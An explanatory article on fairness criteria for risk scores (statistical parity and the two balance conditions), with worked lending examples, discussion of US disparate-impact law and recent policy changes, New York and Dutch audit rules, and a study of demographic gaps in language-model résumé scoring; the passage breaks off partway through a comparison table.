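# Statistical parity, balance for the positive class and balance for the negative class: what they measure and why they conflict

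## Risk scores, groups and base rates

A risk score is a number from 0 to 1 that estimates how likely an outcome is for a particular person, such as a borrower defaulting on a loan or a defendant being arrested again after release. Statistical parity, balance for the positive class and balance for the negative class all compare the average risk scores of two groups of people. Statistical parity means that the two groups have the same average score, counting everyone. Balance for the positive class means that the two groups' averages are equal among people who turn out to have the outcome, and balance for the negative class means that they are equal among people who turn out not to have it.

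*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) named the two balance conditions and distinguished them from statistical parity, an older criterion. The three conditions conflict when the outcome is more common in one group than in the other. A score can then satisfy all three only if people who have the outcome get the same average score as people who do not, which makes the score of little use.

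### Scores and recorded outcomes

Lending is the everyday case. A bank knows some things about an applicant, such as income and past repayments, and uses a statistical model to turn them into an estimate of the chance of default. Write X for what the bank knows and Y for the outcome, with Y = 1 for default and Y = 0 for repayment. The ideal score for an applicant with features x is then

$$r(x) = P(Y = 1 \mid X = x),$$

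the share of people with those features who default. Among all scores that use the same features, this one has the smallest average squared error, as Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2022), in *Fairness and Machine Learning*, explain. Real scores only approximate it, and many use another scale. The credit scores in their case study, which come from the US Federal Reserve, run from 0 to 100 with 0 for the least creditworthy, so a high credit score there corresponds to a low risk score.

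The outcome also needs a definition, because "default" can mean different things. Barocas and colleagues point out that defaults vary in how much of the debt the lender recovers and in how long the borrower has had to pay. The Federal Reserve data use a more specific measure, which is whether a person fell 90 days or more behind on at least one account, or acquired a public record item or a new collection agency account, during a set period. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova, 2021) uses personal-loan applications to the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, with default within five months as the recorded outcome. A borrower who stops paying in month eight counts as a repayer in those data but would count as a defaulter in a two-year study.

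The positive class contains the people recorded as having the outcome the model tries to predict, and the negative class contains everyone else. Nobody knows a person's class when the model produces the score, so an analyst can check the balance conditions only after outcomes are recorded, and only as well as the records allow. A group's base rate is the share of its members in the positive class, so if 40 of 100 borrowers default, the base rate is 0.40. The base rate depends on how the outcome is defined and the period covered, and a longer follow-up would usually raise it.

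The groups can be any two that someone has reason to compare. They are usually defined by race or sex, but Coston and colleagues compared loan applicants from socioeconomically disadvantaged regions of Australia with applicants from elsewhere.

Calibration within groups means that in each group, a share s of the people with score s belong to the positive class. If a lender's score is calibrated for men and women, then one in ten of the men with a score of 0.1 default, and so do one in ten of the women. According to Kleinberg and colleagues, this matters in practice because without calibration, equal scores stand for different risks in the two groups, and a lender who can see group membership has an incentive to treat people with the same score differently. Because calibration is a property of sets of people, Barocas and colleagues warn against reading a calibrated score as the probability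 for one particular person.

A cut-off is the score above which a decision-maker treats a person as high risk. A bank with a cut-off of 0.5 refuses an applicant with a score of 0.6 and lends to one with a score of 0.1.

### What "positive" refers to

"Positive" is used here as in a medical test, where a positive result can be bad news. In the criminal justice example of Kleinberg and colleagues, the positive class is the defendants whom police arrest again. Coston and colleagues likewise code default as 1. But in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) treat Y = 1 as the "advantaged" outcome, such as not defaulting on a loan.

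Ordinary usage does not settle whether repayment or failure to repay is the positive class. *What is a credit score?*, a consumer page from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, describes the score as a prediction of how likely someone is to pay a loan back on time. The Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007) codes the same loans in the opposite direction, starting from credit risk, the risk that the borrower will not pay the loan back as agreed.

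The two balance conditions exchange names when the analyst changes which outcome counts as positive. If a score s estimates the chance of default and the analyst makes repayment the positive outcome, each s is replaced with 1 − s, which estimates the chance of repayment. Repayers move from the negative class to the positive class, so equal average scores among repayers, previously called balance for the negative class, is now called balance for the positive class. The condition on defaulters changes in the opposite direction. If a and b are the two groups' average scores, the difference between them keeps its size but changes sign, since (1 − a) − (1 − b) = −(a − b). Statistical parity keeps its name because it does not depend on the outcome.

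Barocas and colleagues call coding default as "positive" a frequent source of confusion, since it inverts the meaning of false positives and false negatives. Joshi (2025), in *Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms*, trained four models to predict whether former prisoners would reoffend, and took *not* reoffending as the positive outcome. All four had a higher false negative rate for Black people than for white people. Under Joshi's coding, this means that the models more often predicted reoffending for Black people who did not reoffend than for white people who did not. Under the coding that Kleinberg and colleagues use, it would mean that the models more often missed Black people who did reoffend. Reversing the coding also swaps balance for the positive class with balance for the negative class, so anyone comparing papers on these conditions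 needs to check which outcome each paper calls positive.

### An example with 200 people

In this example, groups A and B have 100 borrowers each. Default is the positive outcome, so a higher score is worse for the borrower. To keep the arithmetic short, the model gives only two scores, 0.6 and 0.1.

| Group | Score | People | Default | Repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 60 | 36 | 24 |
| A | 0.1 | 40 | 4 | 36 |
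| B | 0.6 | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| B | 0.1 | 80 | 8 | 72 |

In group A, 36 + 4 = 40 people default, so the base rate is 0.40. In group B, 12 + 8 = 20 default, and the base rate is 0.20.

The score is calibrated within both groups. Among people with a score of 0.6, 36 of 60 default in A and 12 of 20 in B, which is 60% in each group. Among people with a score of 0.1, 4 of 40 default in A and 8 of 80 in B, which is 10% in each group. So if a lender already knows a person's score, knowing their group adds no information about their chance of default. The groups differ in how many people have each score, with three times as many people at 0.6 in A as in B.

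A model can produce this pattern without using group membership. Kleinberg and colleagues assume a scoring rule that has no access to a person's group and note that it can still be biased between groups.

### One formula for the three measures

Coston and colleagues write the three measures as cases of a single formula:

$$\text{disp}(f) = \beta_0\, E[f(X) \mid \mathcal{E}_0] + \beta_1\, E[f(X) \mid \mathcal{E}_1]$$

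Here f(X) is the score that model f gives to a person with features X. E[ · | · ] is the average over the people who meet a condition, and each group has its own condition, written with a curly E. The analyst chooses the two weights, β₀ and β₁. If group B has subscript 0 and group A has subscript 1, setting β₀ = −1 and β₁ = 1 makes the formula equal to A's average minus B's, which we call the gap. A gap of zero means that the fairness criterion being measured holds, in the sense of equal averages.

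The condition in the formula determines whom we average over. If the condition is only "belongs to the group", the formula gives the statistical parity gap. Adding "and Y = 1" restricts both averages to defaulters and gives the gap for the positive class. Adding "and Y = 0" instead restricts them to repayers and gives the gap for the negative class.

For the 200 borrowers the averages come out as follows.

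- **Everyone.** In A, (60 × 0.6 + 40 × 0.1) / 100 = 0.40. In B, (20 × 0.6 + 80 × 0.1) / 100 = 0.20. The gap is 0.20.
- **Defaulters.** In A, (36 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.1) / 40 = 0.55. In B, (12 × 0.6 + 8 × 0.1) / 20 = 0.40. The gap is 0.15.
- **Repayers.** In A, (24 × 0.6 + 36 × 0.1) / 60 = 0.30. In B, (8 × 0.6 + 72 × 0.1) / 80 = 0.15. The gap is 0.15.

The gap among defaulters arises because 90% of A's defaulters have the high score, compared with 60% of B's. Among repayers, the shares are 40% in A and 10% in B. A repayer in A is therefore four times as likely as a repayer in B to have had a score of 0.6, even though that score means the same risk of default in both groups.

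The last two gaps are equal because of the particular numbers used here. In each group, the defaulters' average is 0.25 above the repayers' average (0.55 − 0.30 in A, 0.40 − 0.15 in B). This quantity is the class difference, and the two balance gaps are equal exactly when it is the same in both groups. Real scores rarely meet this condition. For COMPAS, the risk tool for criminal defendants at the centre of a long dispute over racial bias, Coston and colleagues found gaps between Black and white defendants of 0.194 over everyone, 0.156 in the positive class and 0.174 in the negative class.

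With other weights, the formula can measure quantities other than gaps. For example, β₀ = 0 and β₁ = 1 give the average score of one group. An institution might want to lower that average for a historically disadvantaged group, regardless of other groups' averages.

The strict definitions require more than equal averages. Coston and colleagues define statistical parity as independence between score and group, so that the whole distribution of scores is the same in A and B, and they define the balance conditions as the same independence within the positive or negative class. They describe the difference in averages as a common relaxation. Two groups can have equal averages and very different numbers of people at the top of the scale, so the relaxation loses information, but it gives a single number with a size and a direction. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic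 Fairness*, also define the positive-class and negative-class gaps as differences in averages, and argue for treating them as matters of degree. They reason that anyone who worries about inflated scores for a disadvantaged group should worry more when the inflation is larger, and a pass-or-fail test does not measure how large it is.

### Scores and the decisions that follow

The gaps are properties of the scores, and someone still has to decide how to use them. Kleinberg and colleagues note that in practice a score is often one of several inputs given to a judge or a doctor. Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz go further in *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers*, arguing that fairness concerns how decisions affect people's lives, so the term "fair prediction" already confuses prediction with decision.

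For the 200 borrowers, the same gaps in scores can produce different gaps in refusal rates, depending on how much the lender loses on a bad loan. Barocas and colleagues give the example of a lender that loses six times as much on a bad loan as it earns on a good one. Lending to someone with default risk p is then profitable on average when (1 − p) − 6p is above zero, or when p is below 1/7 (about 0.14). This lender refuses everyone with a score of 0.6, which is 60 people in A and 20 in B. If collateral cuts the loss to half of what a good loan earns, the break-even risk rises to 2/3, and the lender accepts all 200 applicants. If the loss is instead ten times the earnings, the break-even risk falls to 1/11, which is below 0.1, and the lender refuses all 200. The groups' refusal rates differ by 40 percentage points in the first case and are equal in the other two, while the gaps in average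 score stay at 0.20 overall and 0.15 within each class.

A bad score can also have consequences other than refusal. According to the CFPB, companies also use credit scores to set interest rates and credit limits, screen tenants and make decisions about insurance. For a person in group A who would have repaid, a score of 0.6 could mean losing a flat or paying slightly more for a loan. The gap among repayers is 0.15 in both cases.

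## Statistical parity

Statistical parity is calculated from everyone's scores, without using their outcomes. Writers use the name for at least three conditions of different strength, and a score can meet one while badly failing another.

*Equal averages*, the version used so far, means that the gap between the groups' average scores is zero. *Equal selection rates* means that the same share of each group scores above one particular cut-off t. For a score S, this is P(S > t | A) = P(S > t | B). *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) defines statistical parity this way for yes-or-no predictions. *Identical distributions*, the strict definition that Coston and colleagues use, means that the selection rates are equal at every cut-off.

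Identical score distributions guarantee equal average scores and equal selection rates. Scores can have equal averages without equal selection rates, and equal selection rates without equal averages. For a yes-or-no prediction, where the only possible scores are 0 and 1, all three conditions are the same because the average is the share of ones.

### Averages and cut-offs

There is an exact connection between average scores and selection rates. Take a person with a score of 0.6 and draw a cut-off at random between 0 and 1. The person is above the cut-off with probability 0.6, because six-tenths of the possible cut-offs lie below their score. In symbols,

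$$s = \int_0^1 \mathbf{1}[s > t]\,dt,$$

where the bracketed term is 1 if s is above t and 0 otherwise. Averaging both sides over the members of a group, and swapping the order of the average and the integral, gives

$$E[S] = \int_0^1 P(S > t)\,dt.$$

A group's average score is the share of the group above the cut-off, averaged over all cut-offs from 0 to 1. The statistical parity gap is the difference between the two groups' shares, averaged over the same cut-offs.

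All 200 borrowers score above any cut-off below 0.1, and none score above a cut-off of 0.6 or more. In between, 60% of group A and 20% of group B score above the cut-off. The shares differ by 40 percentage points over half of the scale and are equal over the other half, so the average difference is 0.20, which matches the gap.

Averaging also allows differences to cancel out. Suppose everyone in group C scores 0.5, while half of group D score 0.1 and the other half score 0.9. Both groups average 0.5, but at any cut-off between 0.1 and 0.9, the share scoring above it differs between the groups.

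| Cut-off | Share of C above it | Share of D above it | Difference (C minus D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 0 to just under 0.1 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| From 0.1 to just under 0.5 | 100% | 50% | +50 points |
| From 0.5 to just under 0.9 | 0% | 50% | −50 points |
| From 0.9 to 1 | 0% | 0% | 0 |

If these are scores for job applicants and higher is better, an employer with a cut-off of 0.7 hires nobody from C and half of D, while one with a cut-off of 0.3 hires everyone from C and half of D. The statistical parity gap in the scores is zero in both cases.

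A large gap in average scores always means a large difference in selection rates at some cut-off, because the gap is the average of those differences across cut-offs, and an average cannot exceed its largest value. Coston and colleagues report a gap of 0.194 between Black and white defendants' average COMPAS scores, so for at least one cut-off, the shares of the two groups above it differ by at least 19.4 percentage points. A small gap in averages does not rule out large differences in selection rates.

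An analyst who wants a single number without this weakness can average the absolute differences instead. For C and D the result is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. Statisticians call this average the Wasserstein-1 distance, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. However, it does not show which group has the higher scores.

The gap between averages also depends on the scale. Squaring every score keeps the candidates in the same order, so an employer who shortlists the top 50 still picks the same people. But C's average falls to 0.25 and D's to (0.01 + 0.81)/2 = 0.41, so the gap changes from zero to −0.16. If two groups have identical score distributions, rescaling keeps them identical. The problem is smaller for scores that estimate a probability, where 0.5 has a fixed meaning, than for scores in points, whose spacing the designer could have chosen differently.

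The average gives every cut-off the same weight, which suits an analyst who does not know how anyone will use the score. A lender whose break-even risk is 1/7 uses only that cut-off, so for its applicants the difference in selection rates at 1/7 matters more than the average.

### Reasons to ignore outcomes

Statistical parity has the practical advantage of not needing outcome records. A bank can calculate the gap between groups on the day it scores its applicants. To check the balance conditions, it has to wait for outcomes, which it never learns for the applicants it refused. According to Bargh and colleagues, this advantage is why many legal and professional frameworks have adopted statistical parity.

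They also warn that some outcome records are poor evidence. Whether a borrower repaid is a fact about the borrower, but whether a past manager hired an applicant may reflect the manager's prejudices. Anyone who checks fairness against such hiring records will be treating any prejudiced decisions as correct.

The moral argument for statistical parity is that the two groups have equal claims to whatever the decision-maker is handing out. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2021), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, find the usual form of this argument in a 2016 paper by Friedler and others, which separates the qualities an employer cares about from the evidence the employer has. For example, an employer may want people who are good at selling but see only their CVs, cover letters and interviews. If two groups are equally good at selling but CVs make one look worse, selecting from both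 at the same rate makes up for the fault in the CVs. Friedler and others call the assumption that the groups are equal "We're All Equal". They call the rival assumption, that the evidence is accurate for both groups, "What You See Is What You Get". Under that assumption, equal rates would mean treating similar candidates differently.

Hertweck and colleagues think that "We're All Equal" combines two separate claims. Groups could be equal in the abilities they have now, or only in the potential they were born with, after which worse schools or fewer connections left one group with fewer developed abilities. If the groups are equal only in potential, a company that selects at equal rates will hire some people who are currently worse at the job, and it can no longer justify equal rates on the grounds that CVs are faulty.

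The company might still have a reason to adopt statistical parity if the schools were unjust. But Hertweck and colleagues present two counterexamples to the rule that parity is required exactly when group differences in the evidence come from unjust disparities or measurement error. Showing that a difference has an unjust origin is therefore not enough to show that this particular employer has to offset it. Someone who argues for parity in hiring also needs an argument about what employers in particular should put right.

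### Perfect predictors and careless employers

Statistical parity ignores outcomes, so it does not measure accuracy. Suppose 40 of the 100 people in group A and 20 of the 100 in group B will default. A lender who can foresee every default gives a score of 1 to the future defaulters and 0 to everyone else. The average scores equal the base rates, 0.40 and 0.20, so the gap is 0.20. Another lender, who has no idea who will default, gives all 200 people a score of 0.3 and has a gap of zero. Hardt and colleagues criticize statistical parity for ruling out the perfect predictor whenever base rates differ.

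When default rates differ between groups, parity makes some wrong yes-or-no decisions unavoidable. Suppose the lender refuses the same share q of each group. Even if it knows exactly who will default, it makes the wrong decision for at least |0.40 − q| of group A and |0.20 − q| of group B, because it refuses more or fewer people than will default. These two shares always add up to at least 0.20. If q is 0.30, the lender refuses 30 people in each group, so it lends to at least 10 future defaulters in A and refuses at least 10 future repayers in B.

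How much this counts against statistical parity depends on whether the recorded base rates are accurate. If they are, the lender made at least 20 avoidable mistakes, but some of those decisions may not have been mistakes if biased measurement produced the difference in base rates.

A different objection applies even when base rates are equal. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan describe a company that hires from two groups at the same rate but chooses carefully in one group and carelessly in the other. Suppose 100 people apply from each group, and half of each group could do the job well. The company interviews the applicants from group A, gives them work tests, and hires 10 people, who all turn out to be good. It picks 10 CVs from group B at random, and on average 5 of those people turn out to be good. The selection rate is 10% in both groups, so statistical parity holds.

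A year later, the employees from group B have the worse record, and a manager who looks only at that record may conclude that applicants from group B are weaker. No one at the company needs to intend this. Barocas and colleagues note that it can happen just because the company has more data about one group or more experience judging its members.

*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2012) describes an employer that satisfies statistical parity by deliberately picking unqualified members of a group, to justify turning the group away later. The paper also gives an example without malice, in which one community steers its most talented students into science and engineering, while another steers them into finance. A firm that treats a finance degree as a sign of talent could take equal shares of both communities and still miss the best candidates from the first.

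Requiring identical score distributions, a stricter version of statistical parity, does not solve this. If the company scored group B properly and then shuffled the scores at random among its members, the distribution of scores in B would not change. Any equality between the groups in average scores, selection rates or distributions would therefore remain, but the scores would be useless for telling who in group B can do the job.

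A hypothetical mortgage example from Bargh and colleagues makes a similar point with unequal base rates. A bank receives applications from 6,000 experienced workers, a third of whom would repay on time, and from 2,000 young workers, a tenth of whom would. It preselects 30% of each group for a full review, which is 1,800 experienced and 600 young workers. In one scenario, the bank's preselection is no better than random, so 33% of the preselected experienced workers and 10% of the preselected young workers would repay, the same as among all applicants. In another, the bank has a better classifier, and 78% (1,400 of 1,800) and 23% (140 of 600) would repay. Only 200 young applicants would repay, so even a perfect classifier could not raise their percentage above 33% while preselecting 600 of them. Selection rates are equal in both scenarios, so a test for statistical parity cannot distinguish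 them.

### The four-fifths rule

US employment law has long used a loose version of equal selection rates. Under the four-fifths rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), an employer compares each race, sex or ethnic group's selection rate with the highest group's rate. Federal agencies generally treat a rate below 80% of the highest as evidence of "adverse impact". If an employer hires 30% of the men who apply, hiring 21% of the women who apply would fall below that threshold (a ratio of 0.70), while hiring 25% would meet it (0.83).

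Because the four-fifths rule compares selection rates by their ratio, it allows a smaller gap in percentage points when few people are selected than when most are. Rates of 2% and 1% fail with a gap of one percentage point, while rates of 100% and 81% pass with a gap of 19. Hertweck and colleagues describe the rule as statistical parity with some leeway. It was meant as a rule of thumb, but they cite a 2020 study in which Raghavan and others found that vendors of hiring algorithms treat it as a hard constraint.

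A low ratio is a first step towards disparate-impact liability, but it has never been enough on its own to make a practice illegal. This liability can apply to an employer who did not intend to discriminate. The Supreme Court introduced it in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), a case about a company that required a high school education or a passing score on an intelligence test for jobs where neither was significantly related to performance. Under the Civil Rights Act as Congress amended it in 1991, the person suing must first show that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer can then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the person suing can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective practice with less disparate impact, which for a scoring model means searching for another model.

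The four-fifths rule is part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. In its guidance *Title VII and AI* (2023), the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal job discrimination law, explained how the same requirements may apply to AI hiring tools.

### The federal retreat since 2025

The federal government has since turned against disparate-impact liability. An executive order of April 23, 2025 directed all agencies to "deprioritize enforcement" of rules that include it, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate-impact liability from its rules for organisations that receive federal money. The Departments of Transportation, the Interior, Commerce and Agriculture made similar changes. In January 2026 the Department of Housing and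 Urban Development (HUD) proposed to rescind its disparate-impact rules and leave the question to the courts, as *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* (Lehman, 2026) explains.

For lenders, the change came with a rule from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) reports that the Bureau removed the "effects test" from its equal credit opportunity regulation, effective July 21, 2026, and took the position for the first time that the underlying statute does not allow disparate-impact claims. Opponents are challenging the rule in court. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) notes that they did not ask for a preliminary injunction, and written arguments are scheduled from September into December 2026.

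The most detailed attack has come in employment law. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion dated June 9, concludes that the Uniform Guidelines are unconstitutional. Its central argument is that an employer who can be sued over unequal selection rates has a reason to equalise them by taking race into account, which is itself discrimination.

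The opinion's main example is the fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, where white firefighters did better than others on a promotion exam. The department could use the results and risk a disparate-impact claim, or discard them because of the racial disparity and deny promotions to people who had earned them. Under the opinion's reading of the law, a hiring requirement is unlawful only if it reflects a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination, and tests and background checks count as job-related unless someone shows otherwise. Statistics on group differences can still be one piece of evidence of intent.

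Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, defends the older approach in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026). She argues that the law is right to judge any screening device by whether it measures what the job requires. She adds that AI systems can reject qualified people for reasons that nobody, including the employer, can adequately explain. This is a problem for a test based on intent, since an employer who cannot explain a model's rejections may not have intended anything by them.

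The Office of Legal Counsel also asserts that nearly every hiring process has a disparate impact on some group. If so, we can learn little from a failed parity test without examining the practice behind it. The same is true of a passed test, as the example of the careless employer shows.

The Guidelines are now partly out of use. The federal government's personnel office removed references to them from federal hiring regulations from July 31, 2026, though NT Lakis expects this to have limited practical effect on private employers (*OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*, 2026). Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has sent a proposal to rescind its own version to the White House for review. According to the National Law Review, the official timetable projected a final rule in November 2026, effective January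 2027, but none appears to have been issued by early December. Rescission would remove the EEOC's version of the four-fifths rule but leave in place the statute that Congress amended in 1991, which private plaintiffs and states can still enforce.

### Scores above the median in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, covers employers who use automated tools to screen people for jobs or promotions. They must have had the tool independently audited for bias within the past year and must publish a summary of the results. Auditors compare groups by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by the two combined, but the law sets no minimum that a tool has to reach.

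If a tool only accepts or rejects people, the auditor divides each category's selection rate by the highest category's rate, as under the four-fifths rule. Many tools instead produce a continuous score and leave the cut-off to the employer. For these, the city's rules define a "scoring rate" as the share of a category that scores above the median of the whole sample. The auditor divides each category's scoring rate by the highest one.

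The city's first draft of the rules, in 2022, compared average scores. Groups C and D have equal averages, so C's ratio would have been a perfect 1. Under the revised rules, C's ratio is 0 if the groups are equal in size, because the median of the combined sample is then 0.5, and half of D but nobody in C scores above it.

But the median is only one cut-off, and an employer who interviews the top 5% of applicants uses a very different one. Suppose half of group C score 0.4 and the other half 0.6, while group D stays as it was. The median is still 0.5, and half of each group is above it. The ratios of scoring rates and of averages are both 1, but an employer with a cut-off of 0.7 still hires nobody from C. An audit at the employer's cut-off would reveal the problem, but a vendor who audits a tool before selling it may not know that cut-off. Publishing scoring rates at several cut-offs would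 be a simple improvement.

### Representativity in the Netherlands

Dutch institutions use a test called demographic population representativity, which at first looks different from statistical parity. It requires a group's share of the people selected to equal its share of the population. Bargh and colleagues name several uses, including a study of whether students who received a government grant were eligible for it and research on the overrepresentation of minorities in the criminal justice system. In its framework for assessing discrimination, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights also requires the test when an organisation uses profiling to choose people for closer investigation.

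Bargh and colleagues prove that this test is the same as equal selection rates. Let the two groups have N₁ and N₀ members and selection rates q₁ and q₀. Representativity for the first group means that

$$\frac{N_1}{N_1 + N_0} = \frac{q_1 N_1}{q_1 N_1 + q_0 N_0}.$$

Cancelling N₁ and multiplying out gives q₁N₁ + q₀N₀ = q₁N₁ + q₁N₀, so q₀ = q₁. The steps also work in reverse, as long as the organisation selects someone. In the mortgage example, young workers make up 25% of both the applicants (2,000 of 8,000) and the people preselected (600 of 2,400).

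The equivalence means that representativity has the same weaknesses as statistical parity. An agency could investigate a representative sample of students while choosing them well in one group and at random in another. Bargh and colleagues recommend checking whether base rates differ between groups before relying on the test. If they do, equal selection rates can conflict with equalized odds, which requires error rates to be equal across groups.

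Statistical parity also depends on who counts as the population. An agency that takes its sample from grant recipients has to compare it with grant recipients, because comparing it with all students would mix the agency's choices with differences in who received a grant. The same problem arose in *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), which the Office of Legal Counsel also discusses. A lower court had relied on the high share of nonwhite workers in an Alaska salmon company's cannery jobs and their low share in its other jobs. The Supreme Court rejected this comparison as proof and required the workers to identify the specific employment practice that caused the disparity.

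### Language models that score job applicants

Audits of language models often use average scores, and some are designed to avoid the problem of unequal base rates. In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025) had five models score about 361,000 résumés for entry-level jobs from 0 to 100. They randomly assigned each résumé a name that suggests a Black or white man or woman. The four groups therefore had the same qualifications on average, and a perfect judge would have given them equal average scores. Any clear gap must come from how a model responds to the identity that the name suggests.

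The gaps were small. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, white women averaged about 0.2 points more than white men, Black women about 0.4 points more, and Black men about 0.3 points less. These models are old, so the figures are weak evidence about the tools employers use now, but they show how an average gap relates to a hiring decision. A gap of 0.3 points out of 100 equals a difference in selection rates of 0.3 percentage points, averaged over all possible cut-offs. At a particular hiring threshold, An and colleagues estimated larger differences, of about 1 to 3 percentage points between otherwise similar candidates. This is probably because the scores bunch together, so a small shift moves many candidates across a cut-off in the middle of the bunch and almost none across a cut-off elsewhere.

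## Balance for the positive class and for the negative class

An employer can satisfy statistical parity while picking carefully from one group and at random from another, because statistical parity doesn't depend on who could do the job. The two balance conditions take this into account by comparing the groups' scores only among people with the same recorded outcome.

For a score S, Kleinberg and colleagues define balance for the positive class as

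$$E[S \mid Y = 1, A] = E[S \mid Y = 1, B],$$

and balance for the negative class is the same equation with Y = 0. Their argument is that people who go on to behave in the same way should get similar treatment, whichever group they belong to. If the repayers in one group get higher default scores than the repayers in another, they have "done nothing to warrant these higher scores". Online advertising is another of their examples, with the positive class made up of users who would be interested in an advert. Women who want to see a football advert should then get the same average score as men who want to see it, even if fewer women do.

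Unlike statistical parity, both conditions allow perfect prediction even when base rates differ. A lender who correctly predicts who will default satisfies both. Neither condition requires accuracy, however, because a lender who gives everyone a score of 0.3 also satisfies both.

The stronger form of the two conditions requires groups to have identical score distributions within a class. When this holds in both classes, researchers call it separation. *The Fairness Field Guide* (Carey and Wu, 2022) lists both balance conditions under separation, along with several conditions on error rates. *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (Xu, 2026) explains that separation allows a prediction to depend on group only through the information that group and outcome share. Xu measures violations by conditional mutual information, which is how much a person's group reveals about their score once we know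 their outcome. It is zero exactly when separation holds, whereas a gap in average scores can be zero even when separation fails.

For the 200 borrowers, both conditions fail in both forms. The two forms are equivalent in this example because there are only two possible scores, so the share of a class that scores 0.6 determines both its average score and its distribution of scores.

### True-positive and false-positive rates

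Suppose the lender uses a cut-off of 0.5, so everyone with a score of 0.6 counts as high risk. The true-positive rate is the share of the positive class that scores above the cut-off, and the false-positive rate is the share of the negative class that scores above it.

| Group | Defaulters above 0.5 | True-positive rate | Defaulters' average | Repayers above 0.5 | False-positive rate | Repayers' average |
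|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 36 of 40 | 90% | 0.55 | 24 of 60 | 40% | 0.30 |
| B | 12 of 20 | 60% | 0.40 | 8 of 80 | 10% | 0.15 |

People below the cut-off have a score of 0.1 and people above it have a score of 0.6, so each average is 0.1 plus half the rate beside it. For example, the average for A's defaulters is 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55. The groups' true-positive rates differ by 30 percentage points, as do their false-positive rates, so both gaps in the averages are 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15.

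With more than two scores, the connection between average scores and selection rates also holds within a class:

$$E[S \mid Y = 1, A] = \int_0^1 P(S > t \mid Y = 1, A)\,dt.$$

The probability inside the integral is A's true-positive rate at cut-off t. So the positive-class gap is the difference between the groups' true-positive rates, averaged over all cut-offs, and the negative-class gap is the same average for false-positive rates. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore describe the balance conditions as generalisations of equal error rates.

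Coston and colleagues use this relationship to search for models with smaller gaps. They replace the full range of cut-offs with N evenly spaced ones and prove that the resulting gap is off by at most 2/N, so with 100 cut-offs the error is at most 0.02. This turns a problem about scores into one about yes-or-no decisions, for which methods already existed.

### Equalized odds and equal opportunity

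Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) named the versions of these conditions that apply to yes-or-no decisions. Equalized odds requires the groups to have equal true-positive rates and equal false-positive rates. Equal opportunity requires only equal true-positive rates. If we treat the decision as a score of 0 or 1, equalized odds is the same as the two balance conditions together, and equal opportunity is the same as balance for the positive class.

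The name "equal opportunity" makes sense only when the desirable outcome is coded as positive. In lending, Hardt and colleagues code repayment as positive, so a true positive is a repayer who gets a loan. At a cut-off of 0.5, the lender in our example accepts 36 of A's 60 repayers (60%) and 72 of B's 80 (90%), which violates equal opportunity by 30 percentage points. If default is coded as positive, the same gap appears as false-positive rates of 40% and 10%. Someone who applied "equal true-positive rates" to default-coded data would therefore be comparing how well the lender catches defaulters in each group, not how often repayers get loans.

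Equalized odds also depends on the cut-off. A lender who refuses all 200 applicants has true-positive and false-positive rates of 100% in both groups, which satisfies equalized odds even though the same scores fail both balance conditions. Two groups can also have equal class averages but unequal error rates at the cut-off in use. As with statistical parity, an auditor who does not know the cut-off can compare averages, but one who does should compare the rates at that cut-off.

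### Who loses from each gap

What a gap means for people depends on what a high score leads to.

| A high score brings | Gap among people without the outcome | Gap among people with the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A burden, such as an investigation | A larger share of the higher-scoring group bears it for nothing | A larger share of the lower-scoring group escapes it |
| Help, such as extra medical screening | A larger share of the higher-scoring group gets help it does not need | A larger share of the lower-scoring group needs help and goes without |

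When the score is used to impose a burden, people usually worry most about imbalance in the negative class, where people who will not default, reoffend or commit fraud get higher risk scores on average in one group than in the other. When the score is used to offer help, they worry more about the positive class, because a decision-maker who relies on the score is more likely to miss people in need who belong to the lower-scoring group.

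A gap in the positive class still matters when a high score brings a burden. Kleinberg and colleagues note that one complaint about COMPAS was that white defendants who went on to commit crimes had lower scores than Black defendants who did. When a high score brings help, a gap in the negative class still matters because unneeded help can do harm, as when extra scans lead to false alarms and biopsies.

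In *The Fairness Handbook* (2022), the City of Amsterdam advises its staff, roughly, to consider which groups a system might harm and how, and then to use a "Fairness tree" to find the fairness measure that fits. This is better than starting from a list of formulas, but the choice of formula still matters a good deal, as the city's own welfare model shows.

### One condition without the other

The two conditions concern different people, so a model can satisfy either one and violate the other. We can show this by keeping group A's scores fixed and changing only how many people in group B have a score of 0.6.

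| Version of the model | B's defaulters at 0.6 | B's repayers at 0.6 | Positive-class gap | Negative-class gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Catches more of B's defaulters | 18 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 0 | 0.15 |
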